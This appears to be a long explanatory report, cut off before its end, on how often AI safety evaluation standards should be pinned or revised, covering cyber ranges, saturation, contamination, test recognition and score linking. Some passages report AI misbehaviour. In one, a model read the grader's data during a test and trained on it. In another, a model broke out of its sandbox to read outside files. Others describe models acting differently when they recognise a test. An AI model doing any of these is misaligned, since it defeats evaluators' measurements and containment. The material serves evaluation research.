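# How often AI safety evaluation standards should change

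## What does it mean to pin an evaluation standard?

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network, or behaves unsafely. An evaluation standard is an agreed way of running such tests and acting on the results. Keeping a standard the same for years lets people compare models from different years, but the tests may miss new risks or become too easy. Changing it often keeps it up to date with the models but makes new results difficult to compare with older ones. How often a standard should change depends on which part is being changed.

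### One test and its users

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body founded in 2023, built a test called "The Last Ones". It is a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which people or AI models can carry out attacks without doing harm. The model starts with access to a small company network and has to extract data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, including scouting the network, stealing login details and moving from one machine to the next. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), these steps are grouped into nine milestones, which are used to score how far a run got. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole attack.

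Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, was the first model to finish the range. In April 2026 AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in. The range had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result did not show how it would perform against a well-defended company.

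Several groups rely on results like this one. Developers compare them with limits they have set in a safety framework, a published policy on which evaluations they run and how they respond to the results. Every member firm of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Governments use the results to advise the public. After AISI reported on a harder range in December 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Regulators also rely on evaluations, which the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out. The US standards agency NIST (2026) counts business decision-makers and procurement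 specialists among the users of evaluation reports.

Buyers, officials and developers need different things from a test. A buyer choosing between two models this month needs both to have been tested on the same version, but doesn't much need results for last year's models. An official who wants to know whether the risk has grown needs those older results too. A developer deciding on safeguards needs a test hard enough to reveal what the newest model can do, even if no older model was tested on it.

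### Method, test and decision rule

An evaluation standard has three layers, which can change at different speeds.

The method is the set of rules on how to test and what to report. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, published guidance of this kind for automated evaluation. Its *Best Practice* (2026) covers how to define the objective and select the tests, among other things. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), advises evaluators to give enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use a result. Such advice can apply to many tests at once and remain valid when any one of them is replaced.

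The test consists of items, a harness and a grader. An item is one question or task, and a benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule. The Last Ones is a single long task. AISI also has a suite of shorter "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text, called the flag. The harness is the software, prompts and tools through which the model takes the test. For The Last Ones, it included Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools, and a simple agent program that lets the model alternate between acting and reading the result. It also allowed up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

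The grader scores the answers. A few lines of code are enough to score a captured flag. Open-ended work is harder to score, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) notes that a language model often grades it. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, language models scored each set of biology laboratory instructions from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 meant that something essential was missing.

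The decision rule consists of a threshold and a consequence. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a coming model, Astra. It tightened security, paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements, and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent.

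The wording of this threshold doesn't specify a test, so OpenAI can leave the threshold unchanged while evaluators replace the tests they use to assess it. For example, when two Astra models solved Zero Energy, AISI's newest range, AISI said that the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. However, leaving out a specific test also makes the threshold vague. Evaluators must judge what counts as "many" and "hardened", so two evaluators with identical scores could disagree on whether a model has crossed the threshold.

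### What has to stay fixed

Pinning means fixing every part of a standard to a named version, so that a later run uses the same test. The word comes from software development, where programmers pin the exact versions of the components their program needs.

Pinning the method is easy because the evaluator only has to cite an edition of the guidance and follow it. To pin the decision rule, the developer has to record the threshold's wording and date, the results that count as crossing it, and the steps that follow. If the rule doesn't name a test, the evaluator has to record separately which test informed the decision.

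Most of the work of pinning an evaluation standard is pinning the test. To pin the test items, the publisher stores the exact tasks and the answer key. The publisher can also release a checksum, a short code computed from these files, without revealing the tasks. Outsiders can use it later to confirm that nobody has altered the files.

The harness needs the same care, because a single setting, such as the token limit, can greatly change the results. In its suite of short cyber tasks, AISI allows each model 2.5 million tokens per task so that results remain comparable over time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, at this limit, one recent model had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take an expert around 40 minutes. When the limit was raised to 50 million, the model had the same chance of completing tasks that take an expert around 4 hours. No model that AISI tested could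 complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Two laboratories could therefore test the same model on identical tasks and report very different abilities because they set different token limits.

For a cyber test, the software environment is part of the task. Zero Energy, a cyber range that AISI built with the security firm SpecterOps, simulates the network of a fictional research company. Unlike earlier ranges, it contains no deliberately planted way in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes some of its setup. The Windows systems had security updates only up to a point before September 2026, and one Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation. Automated protection was running on the machines, but neither people nor AI responded to the intrusion. Anyone repeating the test has to restore all of these conditions,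 because even installing the latest updates, which is normally good practice, would change the test.

Pinning a standard also preserves its mistakes. A faulty router setting in Zero Energy let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, which AISI had not intended. AISI would have to leave the fault in place to compare the next model with these two on equal terms.

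The grader model is perhaps the part most likely to change without anyone noticing. Evaluators often use one through an online service, and the provider may update it under the same name or withdraw it. Pinning the grader means fixing the dated version of the model, the exact grading instructions and the settings that control how random its answers are. An evaluator can avoid depending on the provider by storing a freely downloadable model on its own machines, but that grader will never improve. If the grader has to change, the evaluator can have the new one score a stored set of old answers and see how far the marks shift.

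Finally, the report has to identify the tested model precisely, although the model is not part of the standard. AISI first tested a version of Mythos Preview that solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. It later received a newer version with the same product name, which solved it in 6 of 10, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

### Version numbers for tests

Software developers use semantic versioning to show users how serious a change is. Each release has three numbers, such as 2.4.1, for major, minor and patch. The patch number goes up when the developer fixes a fault without changing how others use the program. The minor number goes up when the developer adds functions and everything old still works. The major number goes up when programs that rely on the old version may break. A major number of zero means the product is in early development and anything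 may still change. The security firm Irregular, for instance, has published a scheme for scoring cyber scenarios, *Introducing SOLVE+*, as version 0.5.

The convention transfers to tests fairly naturally. Correcting a wrong answer key is a patch, adding items is a minor change, and redefining what the test measures is a major change. AISI's move from The Last Ones to Zero Energy was a major change, because succeeding on a hardened network is a different ability from succeeding on a weakly defended one. AISI gave the new range a new name, which avoids confusion.

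The analogy has a weak point, however. A software patch is safe because other programs continue to work, but even a patch to a test may make old scores invalid. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions and the publisher corrects the answer key for six of them. Model A had answered all six correctly but received no credit, so it gains three percentage points. Model B had given the same wrong answers as the old key, so it loses three. If B was ahead by four points before the correction, then without any change to either model, A is now ahead by two.

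If the answers are stored, rescoring a question set costs almost nothing. Repairing the router in Zero Energy would require new runs, even though it also looks like a patch, because it would close a route that the models could use and the old runs can't show whether they would succeed without it. Zorz reports that the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer of the two models, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that rate, repeating Astra's 12 runs would cost about $2,000, excluding staff time, and the older models would need new runs too.

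Minor changes can matter more. AISI's estimates for long cyber tasks rest on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and AISI acknowledges that a larger sample could move the estimates in either direction. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million leaves every task and answer unchanged, but it affects scores enough to deserve a new major version number. A version number is therefore a useful label for what the publisher changed, but it does not guarantee that scores from two versions mean the same thing.

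### Why not simply pin everything?

The reason to pin a standard is to keep scores comparable, so that a difference between two scores reflects the models and not the test. Governments could not answer many of their questions about AI without comparable scores. In July 2026, for example, AISI found that the best freely downloadable models trailed the leading closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber capability, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Evaluators can measure such a lag only with tests that both groups of models have taken.

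Pinning has drawbacks because an unchanged test can lose its value through saturation or contamination. A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. It is contaminated when its items, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data, so that a good score may reflect memorization. Pinning can also limit coverage. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks that their makers had defined in advance. A pinned test of this type cannot detect a danger that nobody had thought of when it was written.

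How pressing this is depends on how fast AI advances. AISI measures this by the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given chance of success, counted in hours of a human expert's work. In December 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling roughly every eight months. Its February 2026 estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The horizon would grow nearly threefold in a year at the earlier rate and almost sixfold at the later one. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI could not yet tell whether they marked a new, faster one.

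AISI's most recent work on the question, from mid-2026, shows that the measured pace also depends on how many tokens the test allows. For models from the preceding year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. Newer models make better use of a large budget, so the low limit holds them back more than it does older models.

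AISI keeps the limit of 2.5 million because it makes models comparable, and because without any limit the success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. But the limit also hides a growing share of what the newest models can do. Even with it, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. Raising the limit gives a more realistic picture of the newest models, but the evaluator must rerun the older ones or give up the trend.

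Building a harder test is the obvious solution, but it takes time. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, longer than one doubling at the February rate. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed. Constantin reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Success rate on the range doesn't distinguish the two Astra models, but they still differ in the median time they needed, which was 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra.

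## How quickly does an unchanged test stop being useful?

Zero Energy became too easy once stronger models arrived, but a fixed test can also fail in other ways. Its items can leak into training data, developers can train for it, models can recognize it, and ideas about what counts as harm can change. It may also miss dangers that emerged after it was written. New items solve only some of these problems.

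### Saturation

A test saturates because models improve while its items stay the same. When the best models get nearly everything right, the few items they miss are either very hard or faulty, and a one-point lead may be luck.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks, drawn mainly from AI developers' reports and highly cited papers. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. If the result is R, their saturation index is exp(−R²), which is 1 when the top five models are tied and approaches 0 when the gap is much larger than chance would explain. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which counts as high saturation, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

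Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, shows how the index works. The top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, a gap of 1 point. The estimated uncertainty was 3.4 points, so R is about 0.3 and the index is 0.92.

That uncertainty is unusually large for a test with 500 items. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of items to keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating the analysis, so Math-500 counts as if it had about 22. With all 500, the uncertainty would be 0.7 points and the index 0.14, which counts as low. When they repeated their analysis with full item counts, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, but the ranking changed little. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated, which depends heavily on the use of the square root.

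The index also doesn't measure how high the scores are. LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions, has an index of 0.99 even though the best models scored only about 79% on it. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, because the models score about the same but could still improve. A new kind of model could spread the scores out again.

Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. That difference alone is not statistically significant, but age still predicted saturation when the researchers analyzed all the features together. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the index depends on uncertainty, which is lower for tests with more items. Benchmarks written by experts resisted saturation better than others of similar age, but open-ended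 questions did no better than multiple choice.

Hiding the items made no measurable difference, though the sample had only eight private benchmarks, too few to rule out a modest benefit. The result makes sense because a model can still get better at the task even when secrecy keeps it from memorizing the answers.

Cybersecurity has some of the clearest cases. The best solve rate on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, rose from 15% in 2024 to 93% by early 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. In April 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's tests and risks, that the model had solved all 35 of the Cybench challenges it was given on each of 10 attempts. Anthropic concluded that Cybench no longer revealed enough about the best models.

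A nearly saturated test can also mislead people who compare models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains why some observers thought GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Some had seen results from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. But scores were near the maximum on many of the benchmarks used to compare GPT-5.5 with the later version, which hid a large difference in the ability to develop working attacks.

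Testing companies describe the same problem. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* says that some recent models have mostly saturated the company's separate tasks, including those rated hard, so it has moved to longer attack scenarios. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, says that the firm's AI agents passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Both companies sell security testing and benefit if people believe that older tests are obsolete. But AISI sells no such product, and its narrow cyber tasks have also become too easy for the newest models.

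New items cure saturation only if they are harder. Another 40 challenges at the level of Cybench would probably be saturated from the start.

### Contamination and training towards the test

Contamination usually happens by accident. Someone publishes a benchmark with its answers, other websites copy it, and developers collect those pages as training data. New test items avoid this problem completely for as long as they stay private. For example, Anthropic tests models on a biological design task from Dyno Therapeutics that uses unpublished sequences and objectives.

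A model can also find the answers during the test. In a forecasting task, Mythos Preview found the data the grader would use and trained its forecasting program on it. Anthropic excluded the affected runs. New test items would not have prevented this, because the test harness gave the model access to the grader's data.

A developer can train towards a test without any leaked items by studying the benchmark's format, producing thousands of similar tasks and training the model on them. The model then improves on that type of task, perhaps without improving much at the real work that the test represents. Armadin used additional training and human expertise to pass the public cyber benchmarks, so its result shows how quickly a determined team can master this kind of test but is weaker evidence of what an ordinary model can do.

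Similar evidence comes from Arena, a website that ranks models by asking people to vote on their answers. Singh and colleagues found in 2025 that training on more Arena-style data improved performance on evaluations derived from Arena, according to Stanford HAI. A high rank may therefore partly reflect training on this kind of data.

When a developer has trained a model on a test's format, new items in that format do little to make the test useful again. The evaluator has to change the type of task or the setting, which makes old and new scores harder to compare.

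### Models that recognize a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would with real users. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures how well models recognize tests, explains that a model may behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Some tests are easy for models to recognize. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements of a Claude model's internal activity that showed signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations.

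It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, in chat and while they controlled a simulated robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused this difference, because an obvious hazard could have made the model both more suspicious and more cautious. In one episode, the model suspected a test and reasoned that refusing might be the correct answer, but carried out the hazardous instruction anyway.

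Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested provide better evidence. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work by Anthropic in which researchers adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that it was less likely to say it was being tested. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that saying they are being tested has little effect on what reasoning models do. The effect probably differs between models and tests, so an evaluator can't correct for it with a single adjustment.

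A model can recognize a test without saying so, so counting the cases in which it mentions a test gives only a minimum for how often it recognizes one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that what a model learns about evaluations in training may make it behave more safely even when it never mentions them. This is a particular problem for a fixed test because the longer it is in use, the more papers and discussions describe it, and later models may train on those descriptions.

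An outside evaluator once declined to issue an alignment assessment, a judgment on whether a model behaves as its developers intend, because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation. Replacing the test items helps if the model had memorized the old ones, but not if it recognizes the scenarios by their artificial style, which new items written the same way would share.

### Changing harms and new risks

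The items in a test can stay sound while opinions change about which answers are harmful. Finding flaws in software, for instance, helps both attackers and the people who repair it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1's safeguards allow all users to search source code for vulnerabilities, while Fable 5's did not. A test that counts such help as a failure would now mark the model down for something its developer permits.

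Anthropic has also changed how it defines when a model becomes dangerous in biology and chemistry. In April 2026, its higher threshold applied to a model that could "significantly help" skilled teams create new weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. Anthropic acknowledged that, read literally, this already covered many models, because they made such teams more productive in general. Under the September wording, the threshold applies to a model that can replace the rare human experts whose absence is the main obstacle. Test results that put a model over the April threshold could therefore leave it below the September one.

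Tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, are changing in a similar way. Axios reported that Anthropic was working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners on a benchmark that measures a jailbreak's effects, whereas earlier tests showed only whether one was possible.

The evaluator needs a new scoring rule, because new test items don't solve any of these problems. They may also be able to apply the rule to stored answers from older models if those answers contain enough detail.

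A risk that nobody foresaw needs a new test. A test of whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests cannot show whether the same model would operate a robot safely, so *SayDo* tests both. Some unforeseen risks appear during other tests. While an outside partner was testing Mythos 5.1, the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. A score for completed tasks would not record this, so someone has to read what the model did before writing a test for it.

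### Estimating a test's useful life

A simple model gives a rough estimate of how long a test lasts before it saturates. Suppose the best AI system's log-odds of success, defined as the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a success rate p, rise by a constant amount r each month. The success rate then follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again near the top.

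A test is most useful while the best models score between about 10% and 90%. Below that range nearly every attempt fails, and above it nearly every attempt succeeds. The log-odds are −ln 9 at 10% and ln 9 at 90%, so the time between them is

useful life = 2 ln 9 / r ≈ 4.39 / r months.

At r = 0.3, this is about 14.6 months. If the best model already scores 40% when the test comes out, the top score reaches 90% in less than nine months at the same r.

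The formula gives very different useful lives for different tests when applied to scores from Stanford HAI. GAIA consists of multistep questions that an assistant might have to answer, Humanity's Last Exam consists of difficult academic questions, and WebArena tests whether a model can complete tasks on websites. The starting score for Humanity's Last Exam comes from the previous year's edition, Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*. Stanford HAI gives only approximate dates for Cybench and WebArena, so the periods for those two tests are estimates.

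| Benchmark | Best score | Period | r per month | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 20% to 74.5% | 8 months | 0.31 | 14 months |
| Cybench | 15% to 93% | about 1.5 years | 0.24 | 18 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.8% to about 39% | 1 year | 0.16 | 28 months |
| WebArena | 15% to 74.3% | about 2.5 years | 0.09 | 47 months |

Stanford HAI warns that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". These figures suggest that tests last one to four years, which fits better with the same chapter's remark that harder tests often stay useful for only a few years. However, the figures stop in early 2026, before Mythos Preview and later models.

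Faster progress shortens a test's useful life. If a model's chance of success depends on the ratio of task length to the model's time horizon, a test's useful life is proportional to the horizon's doubling time. AISI lowered its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks from eight months to 4.7. A cyber test that would have stayed useful for 25 months at the earlier rate would stay useful for less than 15 at the later one.

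Real scores depart from this curve partly because the formula assumes steady progress, while models can improve suddenly. In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a cyber range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The newer version then completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. One new model can saturate a test with a single task, as happened with Zero Energy, and scores on such a test never form a gradual curve.

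The formula also treats all items as equally difficult. Most benchmarks mix easy and hard items, so the average score rises early on the easy ones and then more slowly on the rest. The formula also assumes that a perfect model would score 100%. Stanford HAI cites a review that found invalid questions in all nine benchmarks it examined. If a tenth of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect model scores about 90% and the curve flattens there.

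Finally, r depends on how evaluators run the test. AISI found that newer models gain most from extra tokens, so an evaluator who raises the token limit each year will measure a higher r, and a shorter useful life, than one who keeps it fixed.

### What saturation means in a safety test

People lose a way to rank models when an ordinary benchmark saturates, but saturation of a dangerous-capability test removes evidence that a model is safe to release. Such a test often works as a "rule-out", meaning that its tasks are easier than the dangerous activity itself, so a model that fails them almost certainly can't do that activity. Passing doesn't prove that a model can do it, but once every new model passes, the test can no longer rule the danger out.

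Anthropic had used a set of AI research tasks to show that its models were far from being able to replace its research staff or double the pace of AI progress. Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, exceeded top human performance on these tasks. Anthropic wrote that the tasks no longer provided evidence that the model was below that threshold.

The remaining evidence was weaker. Anthropic surveyed 18 employees, one of whom thought the model could already replace a junior researcher or engineer. The company also combined hundreds of benchmarks into one index to see whether progress was speeding up. Progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the later period as in the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic divided them. The index was imprecise because few benchmarks were difficult enough for the model. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold, mainly because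 staff who used it every day did not find it close to replacing senior colleagues. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model, and admitted that outsiders would find its basis hard to assess.

A high score on a saturated test can also leave a developer to decide on safeguards without knowing whether the model has crossed a risk threshold. In September 2026 Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual safeguards could run an online influence campaign. The model scored in the range linked to one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets.

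A model that refuses every harmful request in a test may be safe, or it may have learned to refuse requests that sound like the ones in the test. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that two widely used sets of harmful requests contain far more openly alarming words than real misuse does. An evaluator can check whether a model relies on such wording by putting the same requests into ordinary language and seeing whether it still refuses. Without that check, a refusal test can stay in use long after it has stopped measuring safety, because evaluators see no reason to replace it when models get perfect scores.

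## What is lost when a test changes, and can old and new scores be linked?

Harder items or a new scoring rule can make a worn-out test useful again, but the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. Suppose last year's best model scored 69% on version 1 of a test, and this year's best scores 52% on version 2. Nobody can tell from the two scores alone whether the new model is weaker or the new items are harder. School testing agencies have dealt with this problem for decades, and AI evaluators now use some of their methods.

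### How each change breaks the comparison

New items can change a score even if they are no harder than the old ones, because they can change the mix of topics. A model that solves 80% of web security tasks and 40% of cryptography tasks scores 60% on a test with equal numbers of both. If a revised test has three web security tasks for every cryptography task, the same model scores 70%.

A change of harness affects some models more than others. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect. METR (2026) compared the two harnesses by running five models in both on the same tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, while the three Claude models showed no clear difference, so no single correction would have suited all five. On a revised set of tasks, the three models that METR checked had almost the same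 time horizons in both harnesses. A correction based on one set of tasks may therefore be wrong for another.

A new grader can change scores even when the answers stay the same. Suppose the old grader marks answers from 1 to 10 and the pass mark is 5. If the new grader is one point stricter and a fifth of the answers had scored exactly 5, the pass rate falls by 20 percentage points.

Changing a threshold doesn't change the scores, but it makes decisions from before and after the change hard to compare. After Anthropic narrowed its definition of a dangerous model in biology and chemistry, fewer models could count as dangerous, even if none of them had become safer. This is the easiest kind of change to correct for, because the developer can apply both definitions to the same results and publish both verdicts.

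The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says in its best-practice document that evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria and graders, so that differences in grading don't affect the comparison. Prompts and settings can vary with the purpose. Evaluators should keep a prompt constant if they want to know how models respond to it, but to find out what each model can do, they should look for prompts that suit it, because a prompt that works badly with a model reveals little about its abilities.

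Tests for dangerous capabilities usually have the second purpose, since a determined attacker would also look for the best prompt. The evaluator then has to put similar effort into prompting every model. Spending two weeks improving prompts for a new model but only an afternoon on an old one would exaggerate progress. The network also advises evaluators to tune prompts on different items from those they report, and suggests keeping 20–30% of items for the final score, or 40 to 60 items on a 200-item test. Any items meant to link two versions of the test should be among those kept back, because tuning prompts on an item makes it easier for that model.

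The rule on scoring must still allow evaluators to replace a faulty grader. The network also recommends storing every answer, which makes rescoring possible. The document mainly covers automatically graded question sets and leaves tests of AI agents, safeguards and behavioral tendencies to other guidance, although many of its practices also suit agents. Cyber ranges like The Last Ones are therefore outside its main scope.

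### The 1986 reading scores

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of US students at ages 9, 13 and 17. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) describes how reading scores in 1986 appeared to fall substantially among 9- and 17-year-olds but rise slightly among 13-year-olds. Taken at face value, the results meant that many American children had become much worse readers in two years. Officials were suspicious and delayed the results by at least four months to investigate, according to *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988).

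The test had also changed. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) described the plans, which included a new definition of the age groups and a single testing period in spring instead of three during the school year. In June 1988 a panel of experts concluded that changes in design and administration had caused the steep drops, perhaps by hurting the performance of poorer students. *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design* (Rothman, 1988) reported that one member, the Harvard education professor Jeanne Chall, disagreed and argued that the declines were real.

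*The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) gave a longer analysis. As Education Week (1990) summarized it, reading had declined slightly at all three ages in 1986 and returned to its 1984 level by 1988. The much larger drop in the 1986 results probably appeared because NAEP had asked the 1984 questions in a different context. Chall may therefore have been partly right, but the changed test made it very hard to tell how much of the drop was real. NAEP again decided not to report the 1986 results.

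The questions used to measure the trend were the same in both years, so keeping some questions is not enough if the testing conditions change. For an AI model, those conditions include the harness, the token limit and any other questions in the same conversation. The analysis advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure," and recommended using new questions to measure long-range trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

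NAEP kept changing its tests, however, and went on to maintain two series, a main assessment with reading trends from 1992 and a long-term assessment that allows comparisons back to 1971. Their trends don't quite match in the years they both cover.

### Testing old models again

The most direct way to compare two versions of a test is to give both to the same models. If the models haven't changed, any difference in their scores comes from the test or from chance. Evaluators can run both versions on new models for a while, or run the new version on old models.

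METR did the latter in January 2026, when it revised the tasks it uses to estimate time horizons, here measured at a 50% chance of success. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, raising the total from 170 to 228. It also changed the definition or estimated human time of another 53. Many of the tasks it changed or removed had confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

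| Model | Horizon on old suite | Horizon on revised suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 0314) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Most new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, but those were wide, with GPT-5's running from 68 to 281 minutes. Estimates also tended to fall for older models and rise for newer ones, which made progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

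GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of GPT-4 (version 1106) on the old suite and 59 times on the revised one. Comparing the old estimate for GPT-4 with the new one for GPT-5 would give a ratio of 25, which is not the result on either suite.

Evaluators can use this method only while the old models are available. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer public, the oldest needed large changes to the harness, and some had never been close enough to the best models to affect the trend. To estimate the trend since 2019, METR therefore had to combine old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new ones for later models. The combined series had the same doubling time as the original, about 196 days. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both series share the same earliest points.

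An evaluator can reduce this risk by storing a freely downloadable model and running it on every new version of the test. But the best such models trail the leading closed ones, so they may fail all the hardest items, where linking old and new scores matters most.

### Anchor items and the Rasch model

When old models are no longer available, evaluators can use test items to link old and new scores. They keep some items, called anchor items, unchanged in both versions of the test and measure how difficult those items are in each. This requires separating an item's difficulty from the ability of the models that attempt it.

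The simplest is the Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. If an AI model has ability θ and an item has difficulty b, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

The chance of success is 50% when ability (θ) equals difficulty (b). The difference θ − b is the log-odds of success, the same quantity used to estimate a test's useful life.

Only the difference between ability and difficulty affects the result. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty would not change any of the probabilities, so someone has to choose where zero is. A common choice is to set a test's average item difficulty to zero. Two versions analyzed separately will then usually have different zeros, so an ability of 0.6 on one scale may not mean the same as 0.6 on the other.

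Suppose the items in version 1 have an average difficulty of 0. Model A has an ability of 0.8 and scores 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)), or 69%. Half of the items in version 2 are anchor items and half are new. On version 2's own scale, the new items have a difficulty of 0.5 and model B has an ability of 0.6, so B scores 1/(1 + e^(−0.1)), or 52%, on the new items. To keep the arithmetic simple, all items within each group are equally difficult.

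B appears weaker because its score and ability are both lower. But the anchor items, which haven't changed, average 0 on the first scale and −0.5 on the second, so the second scale's zero must be 0.5 higher than the first's. Adding 0.5 to every number on the second scale converts it to the first.

| | On version 1's scale | On version 2's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor items | 0 | −0.5 |
| New items | 1.0 | 0.5 |
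| Model A | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Model B | 1.1 | 0.6 |

B is in fact the more capable model, with an ability of 1.1 against A's 0.8. The link also predicts that B should score 75% on version 1 and that A should score only 45% on the new items, and an evaluator could check both predictions.

Adding a fixed number of percentage points to the new scores would work less well, because the drop depends on the model's ability. Model A would fall 24 points, from 69% on version 1 to 45% on the new items. A much stronger model, with an ability of 3, would fall only 7 points, from 95% to 88%. On the Rasch scale, the new items are 1.0 harder for both models.

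The precision of the link depends on the number of anchor items. If an anchor's difficulty typically shifts by 0.5 between versions for reasons specific to that item, 25 anchors give a standard error of 0.5/√25, or 0.1. Halving that error would take 100 anchors, which a cyber range with one long task can't provide.

### Other ways to build a common scale

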